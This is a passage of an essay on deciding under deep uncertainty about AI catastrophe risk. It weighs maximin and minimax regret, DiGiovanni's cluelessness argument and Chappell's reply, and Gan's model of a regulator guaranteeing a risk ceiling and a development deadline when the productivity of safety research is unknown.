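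Testing the measure first can avoid much of this harm. Suppose a safe trial costs a tenth of the full price and shows whether the measure works, and the optimist stops if it doesn't. His worst expected loss then falls from 1.2% of V to 1.01%, and his maximum regret from 0.2% to 0.095%. Maximin still rules out the trial because 1.01% is slightly worse than 1%. Ruling out a trial that costs so little and could reduce the loss to 0.6% is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer minimax regret or robust decision making for a choice like this.

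### Whether some options can't be ranked

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that we can be too uncertain about the consequences of our actions to rank those actions. His argument concerns impartial altruism, which counts an action's effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. To prefer one action on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. DiGiovanni thinks we understand the consequences too coarsely to have such a reason. We can compare two actions only if one is better under every plausible way of evaluating them, and he thinks no pair meets this condition.

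In the example, a small improvement to the measure may not settle the choice. Suppose the risk is 1%, and every probability of backfiring between 20% and 80% is defensible. The net result of the measure then ranges from a gain of 0.28% of V to a loss of 0.08%. Reducing the cost from 0.1% to 0.09% of V only changes the range to between a gain of 0.29% and a loss of 0.07%, so the optimist still can't rank the options. If he were exactly indifferent, even that small saving would persuade him to fund the measure.

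Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that some credence in being able to predict long-term effects is enough to answer cluelessness. The possibility that we know nothing about them "drops out" because it gives us no reason to act either way. He compares it to moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, which many philosophers ignore for the same reason when deciding what to do.

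DiGiovanni replied in a comment on the post that Chappell's argument doesn't work when expected values are imprecise, because adding a small reason in favour of one option doesn't necessarily make the options comparable. He accepted that the argument might work against a weaker case for cluelessness that uses precise probabilities.

Their disagreement depends on whether cluelessness means treating the measure's expected value as zero or as a range. Suppose the optimist gives 1% credence to a view on which the measure gains 0.28% of V, and 99% to being clueless. If cluelessness means zero, the measure has a small positive expected value, as Chappell would expect. If it means a range from a loss of 0.08% of V to a gain of 0.28%, the measure's overall expected value could still be a loss of about 0.076% of V.

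DiGiovanni is therefore right that 1% credence isn't always enough. But in this example, the optimist could recommend the measure if he gave the favourable view more than about 22% credence, because the expected result would then be positive throughout the range.

Several other objections target DiGiovanni's conclusion more directly.

One objection is that we always have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts this but says that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to prefer either option. The same answer applies to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which shows that a government must act on something but not that any particular estimate is right.

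Another objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. He replies that not knowing which effects are larger is different from believing they are equal. If we discovered a new consequence, it should also change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, so the balance wouldn't last.

Critics also warn that people who can't rank their options may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. For example, a funder who can't rank an AI project against either a $1 million or a $900,000 grant for malaria nets might exchange the $1 million grant for the AI project, then exchange the AI project for the $900,000 grant. DiGiovanni answers that this objection assumes people must ignore their earlier choices when making later ones. A funder who remembers the original grant can refuse the second exchange.

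The competition essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks when our understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that we should stop ranking options when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every safety measure. If a measure is certain to halve the risk and every defensible probability is above 0.2%, comparing its direct costs and benefits gives the same result whichever of those probabilities we use.

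His conclusion also leaves other values intact, including honesty and compassion. A government that aims to protect people alive today can set aside many of the distant consequences that concern him, but it still has to consider whether its AI policy might backfire within those people's lifetimes.

### Guarantees that cover every possibility

A regulator might want to guarantee a result even when an important quantity is unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when this is possible in a model of AI development where nobody knows how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises to delay each stage of development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't overtake. The regulator can guarantee this only if a single policy keeps both promises at every level of productivity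 it can't rule out.

Gan takes most of his figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes them as a scenario, not as estimates. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if they used all the company's computing power and worked at the level of productivity that fits the example.

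The deadline allows 30 months. If research is less than about 57% as productive as in the example, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too little, and the company can't keep both promises under any policy. The company also needs computing power to develop its systems, so research must be somewhat more productive than that for a policy to work.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, it needs only an eighth of the total for development instead of half. If it uses the rest for safety research, it keeps both promises when productivity is at least 69% of the level in the example. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers receive no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would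 have received over five years. Gan doesn't determine whether another policy would work between 57% and 69%.

The guarantee doesn't require a best guess about productivity, but it does require a lower limit. If the regulator won't rule out any value, safety research might achieve almost nothing, and the regulator can't guarantee a ceiling on danger lower than the level the final system would reach without that research. Better evidence would also reduce the value customers lose under the guarantee. If productivity were known to match the example, the company could begin with 7.5 months of safety research and customers would lose only 4.1% of five-year value.

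In the model, a pause may also do less good than people expect, because it stops the danger from creating stronger systems but existing systems remain dangerous while people use them. The value of a pause depends on what researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, they learn about four times as fast if the company moves its development computing power to safety research as they do if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

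Gan finds that the productivity needed for a guarantee doesn't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the overall risk. It can change if the ceiling stays fixed. Suppose every danger in the model scales with the overall risk, and the estimates in the opening example apply to this period of development. At 99%, safety research would have to be at least 74% as productive as in Gan's example for any policy to keep both promises. The pessimist's correction to 90% lowers this minimum to 64%, so her humility could make a guarantee possible. The optimist's correction makes no difference, because at both 0.01% and 1% the final system would stay below the ceiling without any safety research.
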